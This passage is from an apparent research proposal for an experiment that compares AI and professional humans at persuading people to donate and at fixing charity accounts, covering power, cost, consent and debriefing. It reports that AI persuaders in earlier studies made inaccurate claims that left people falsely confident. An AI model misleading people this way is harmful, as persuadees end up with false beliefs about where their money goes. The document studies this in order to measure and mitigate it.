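Persuadees know that their partner may be a person or an AI, but not which. An instant reply of 300 words would reveal that the partner is an AI, so the software holds every message for at least ten seconds. Over six or seven replies, this delays the AI by about a minute in total. Researchers ask persuadees only once, after the final donation decision, to guess whether their partner was a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask, because most of their persuadees had several conversations and the question could have affected the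 later ones.

The control group has neutral conversations with an AI on the same schedule, with the same bonus to keep or give away. If the campaign has six sessions, the control needs six too, because three weeks of attention alone may make people more generous.

Software can calculate how much money a performer recovers in the agent task, but people have to check for harmful errors. These judges should know the accounts well but not know who did the work. When Kwa and colleagues had software repairs graded twice, the scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91 for maintainers and 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors.

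### Outcomes and the decision rule

The main outcome in both domains is the share of the available money that the performer secures, minus penalties, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's lead is its average score minus the human average.

Three months later, the researchers measure how much of the result has lasted. In the persuasion task, they count the donations that people have not reduced or canceled. In the agent task, they run three months of new payments through the corrected accounts and count the money the charity collects.

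The researchers also calculate the human-relative advantage from long-run averages. With 50 professionals in a group, an advantage near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.14. That is too imprecise for the main measure, but precise enough to check whether a difference in points is large by human standards.

The researchers should choose one main cell in advance. Requiring a clear gap in all eight cells would be too strict, because even if the gap were real in every cell and each test had an 80% chance of detecting it, all eight independent tests would detect it only 17% of the time. The best choice is the long task against professionals at higher stakes, because existing evidence is weakest there.

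The experiment must first reproduce the apparent gap by comparing short, low-stakes persuasion against novices with long, high-stakes agent work against professionals. If persuasion is ahead in that unmatched comparison, the following rule applies to the difference in the main cell, calculated as the AI's lead in persuasion minus its lead in agency.

| Result in the main cell | Conclusion |
|---|---|
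| The 95% confidence interval is entirely above zero | The gap survives |
| The 95% confidence interval is entirely below zero | The gap reverses |
| The 90% confidence interval lies within a small margin around zero | The gap practically disappears |
| Anything else | The experiment does not settle the question |

If the long-run human-relative advantage clearly supports the opposite answer, the researchers report that the answer depends on the scale. They publish the rule, the margin and the analysis code before the first case. McCaslin and colleagues likewise ask developers to state which results would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

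The plan should also cover foreseeable problems. Velez and colleagues registered their analyses before collecting outcomes but listed six departures from their plan. For example, they added features to the chatbot when too few people were hearing its arguments, and they canceled a second final survey because the first effect was so small. Deciding in advance how to handle low contact rates or small effects leaves less room for choices that favor one result.

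### Sample size and cost

Hackenburg and colleagues' study of canvassers and opinions offers a starting point. With 975 canvasser conversations, AI's lead of 5.9 points had a confidence interval from 4.3 to 7.5, which implies a standard error of about 0.8. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. A difference between two such leads has a standard error of

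√(0.82² + 0.82²) ≈ 1.15

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need a standard error of 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, about 1,000 conversations would have to become

1,000 × (1.15 / 1.07)² ≈ 1,160

per human group. This assumes that the AI groups grow in proportion and that the agent scores are as precise as the opinion ratings.

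Estimates for donations are less precise. In the fundraising study, which had a similar number of canvasser conversations, the interval around AI's 14.7-point lead implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between two such leads would take about 5,300 conversations per human group. With 1,160, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 6.4 points or more. That is less than half of the 14.7-point lead, so 6.4 points is a reasonable margin for the decision rule. If the true gap were zero, the experiment would have about a 75% chance of showing that it is practically zero, meaning within this margin.

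At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, the talking time for 1,000 14-minute conversations costs about £33,000, and for 1,000 six-session campaigns about £196,000. The table gives the cost of the whole design, assuming 1,160 cases per group, 14-minute sessions and the same pay for both kinds of professional.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Professionals' working time | £1,061,000 |
| Novices' working time, at £12 an hour | £91,000 |
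| Persuadees' time, at £12 an hour | £182,000 |
| Money at stake in both domains | Up to £536,000 |
| Total | Up to £1,870,000 |

The total leaves out preparation, bonuses, waiting time, AI use and the researchers' salaries. Raising every group to 5,300 cases would cost more than £8 million.

Dropout raises the cost of campaigns further, because the main analysis has to count everyone the software assigned, including those who leave. If a share *r* of persuadees stay and those who leave are unaffected, the average effect shrinks to *r* times its full size, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/*r*². If 81% stay, the share that completed Velez and colleagues' final survey, the required sample grows from 1,160 people to about 1,770. If 31% stay, the share that finished all of Carrillo and colleagues' sessions, it grows to about 12,200. Paying people more to attend would probably be cheaper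 than recruiting ten times as many.

Agent tasks have a different problem, because cases by the same performer are not independent. If *n* cases come from performers who do *m* cases each, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent cases, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between performers. Fifty fundraisers with about 23 persuadees each would lose almost nothing, because individual persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies differed so little that ρ is about 0.001. Accounts staff may differ much more. If ρ were 0.2, their 1,160 cases would be worth only about 215. Researchers could match the planned precision with about 420 staff who do five cases each, so in agency they should spend money on more people before they pay for more cases per person. The AI likewise needs many different sets of accounts.

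### Long persuasion is partly an agent task

A real campaign also requires planning, memory, good timing and access to people. An AI that argues very well but forgets what someone said last week, or writes to people who never reply, may do worse than an average fundraiser. Agent work requires some of the same abilities, so comparing it with such a campaign would measure those abilities on both sides.

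Debt collection involves the same mixture. In Choi and colleagues' study, human callers could choose for much of the day which of their assigned borrowers to call. The most productive callers chose mainly by how recently a borrower had used the lender's app, although the lender thought skill at choosing cases mattered little. People also made nearly one more call a day to each borrower than AI did. To remove the effect of these extra calls, Choi and colleagues compared only the first call each borrower answered. But borrowers who answered AI may have differed from those who answered people, so random assignment no longer guaranteed a fair comparison.

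Two fundraisers by AI agents show how much access can matter. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes four agents with their own computers that raised money for charity for about two hours a day over 30 days in 2025. They collected $1,984 but struggled with email forms and file sharing, according to an AI-written summary from AI Digest. A year later, much more capable agents raised only $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the earlier donations had come from people following the project.

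The newer agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents. One of them, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the human administrators had placed restrictions on unsolicited outreach to people. Tekofsky warns that the two years are not a controlled comparison. The totals are weak evidence of whether the newer agents were less convincing to those who listened.

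### Guaranteed conversations and attention to be won

The proposed experiment separates these abilities by running the long persuasion task in two ways, each with both AI and professionals.

In the guaranteed-contact arm, researchers schedule all six conversations in advance and pay persuadees to attend them. The performer can reread every earlier conversation, so a poor memory matters less. This arm estimates the effect of six conversations that people have a good reason to attend. It comes closest to measuring persuasion alone, so its results go into the main calculation of the gap.

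In the attention-seeking arm, each performer gets a list of people who have agreed to receive messages for three weeks. The researchers pay these people for joining and for making the final donation decision, but not for replying. The AI and the professionals have the same kind of account, the same number of messages per person and the same total working time, which they can divide as they like. This arm estimates the intention-to-treat effect of being on a performer's list, which depends on skill at persuading as well as skill at planning and getting replies.

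The two arms can produce opposite rankings, as in this invented example.

| | AI | Professionals | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect with guaranteed contact, in points | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Share of people who reply when replying is optional | 30% | 60% | |
| Effect with attention to be won, in points | 6.0 | 7.2 | −1.2 |

The last row assumes that people who choose to reply are as easy to persuade as those paid to talk, and that an unanswered message has no effect. Either assumption could be wrong, because people who reply may already like the charity, and repeated messages may annoy the rest. The difference between the arms therefore measures how the need to win attention affects AI's lead, rather than agency alone.

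Researchers can isolate the effect of planning by assigning the planner and the speaker separately. An AI or a professional decides whom to contact, when and about what, and an AI or a professional then holds the conversation. Comparing the four combinations shows how much of a campaign's success comes from each role. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, an entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry, describes a precedent with 7,839 borrowers. The trial varied who decided on the calls, while the same team of people made them in both groups.

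The attention-seeking arm needs a larger sample for the same reason that dropout requires one. At a 30% reply rate, the required sample grows from 1,160 people to about 12,900. At the 1.7% response rate from the 2026 midterm campaign, it would grow to about 4 million. Even recruiting people is hard without an existing panel. Velez and colleagues sent invitations to 4.97 million voters, and about one in 1,100 enrolled. The arm therefore starts with people who have already agreed to receive messages, so its results can't be used to predict how strangers would respond.

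### Cheaper designs

A research group that cannot spend nearly £2 million could start by giving novices METR's short tasks, which already have results for professionals and AI. At £12 an hour, 1,160 novice attempts of 15 minutes would cost about £3,500. The researchers would also have to run a current AI model on the same tasks, ideally one that has already taken part in a persuasion experiment with crowd workers. This would fill the missing cell for short agent work and show how much the choice of baseliners contributes to the apparent gap. It would not test campaigns or higher stakes, and if the novices failed every task, it would show only that the tasks were unsuitable for them.

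The experiment could compare the AI with the same people in both domains. For example, a few hundred crowd workers could each hold several persuasive conversations and correct several sets of accounts. Differences in age, education or motivation between two groups then could not create the gap, but the workers would still have more practice at one task than the other. Managers of small charities could be a professional comparison group, because many of them both raise money and keep the accounts. But a manager who does both jobs may be worse at each than a specialist, so the results would not show whether AI beats the best fundraisers or accounts staff.

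Another option is to add professional canvassers to an existing field study. Velez and colleagues assigned 632 voters to a single open conversation with an AI about basic income. A repeat of the study could have canvassers hold the same conversation with another 632 voters. At 14 minutes per voter, their talking time would cost about £21,000. This would test whether AI's lead holds among voters recruited from public records instead of a survey panel. It would include neither a human equivalent of the eight weeks of covert persuasion nor an agent task.

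Real fundraising would give such a study higher stakes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that an openly labeled AI fundraiser helped bring in $2 million across 50 institutions in less than a year. There is no comparable total for human fundraisers. If universities randomly assigned similar donors to the AI or to their own staff, they could measure the AI's advantage over many months, with donors giving their own money. But they could not easily tell whether a difference came from better conversations or better planning, and staff who already knew the donors would start with an advantage.

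Of these designs, testing novices on old agent tasks offers the most information for the money, because it would complete one matched cell for a few thousand pounds. The main cell requires testing both long agent work and long persuasion against professionals under equal conditions, and none of the cheaper designs does that.

### Consent, debriefing and covert persuasion

The experiment does not need covert persuasion. Before joining, people learn that someone will try to persuade them to give money away, that this may be a person or an AI, and that they can keep the whole bonus. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and Carrillo and colleagues had them acknowledge that they would be talking to an AI. Such warnings may make people more cautious, but giving everyone the same warning should distort the comparison less than warning only those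 paired with the AI.

Carrillo and colleagues asked participants whether they had struggled to pay their bills in the past year. The same question could exclude people for whom £10 a month is a serious temptation or loss. Performers must stop persuading anyone who shows distress, as Velez and colleagues instructed their chatbot to do in a pilot on social media. Their software also immediately alerted the researchers to unsafe conversations. In the attention-seeking arm, every message is labelled as part of a study and includes a way to stop further messages, and performers may not contact anyone outside their list.

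False claims need correction even when they have little effect on donations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so persuadees could leave with false beliefs that they regard as new knowledge. After the final conversation and donation decision, each persuadee should receive a list of the false claims they heard, with corrections, and a chance to change the donation before the first payment.

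Early debriefing affects the three-month result, because a persuader who made many false claims will probably lose more donations. Waiting until the end would give a cleaner measure of how long persuasion lasts, but early correction is better because it doesn't leave people misinformed for three months while they pay. The researchers can record the donation before and after the correction, which shows how much of each persuader's success depended on false claims. They can wait until after the follow-up to reveal whether the partner was an AI, as long as the consent form says so.

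Publishing every conversation would help others check the results, but it carries risks. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive AI. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot safely publish details give them to an independent third party that can publicly confirm the findings. The same arrangement would suit this experiment. The scores and analysis code would be public, and only an outside reviewer would see the conversations.
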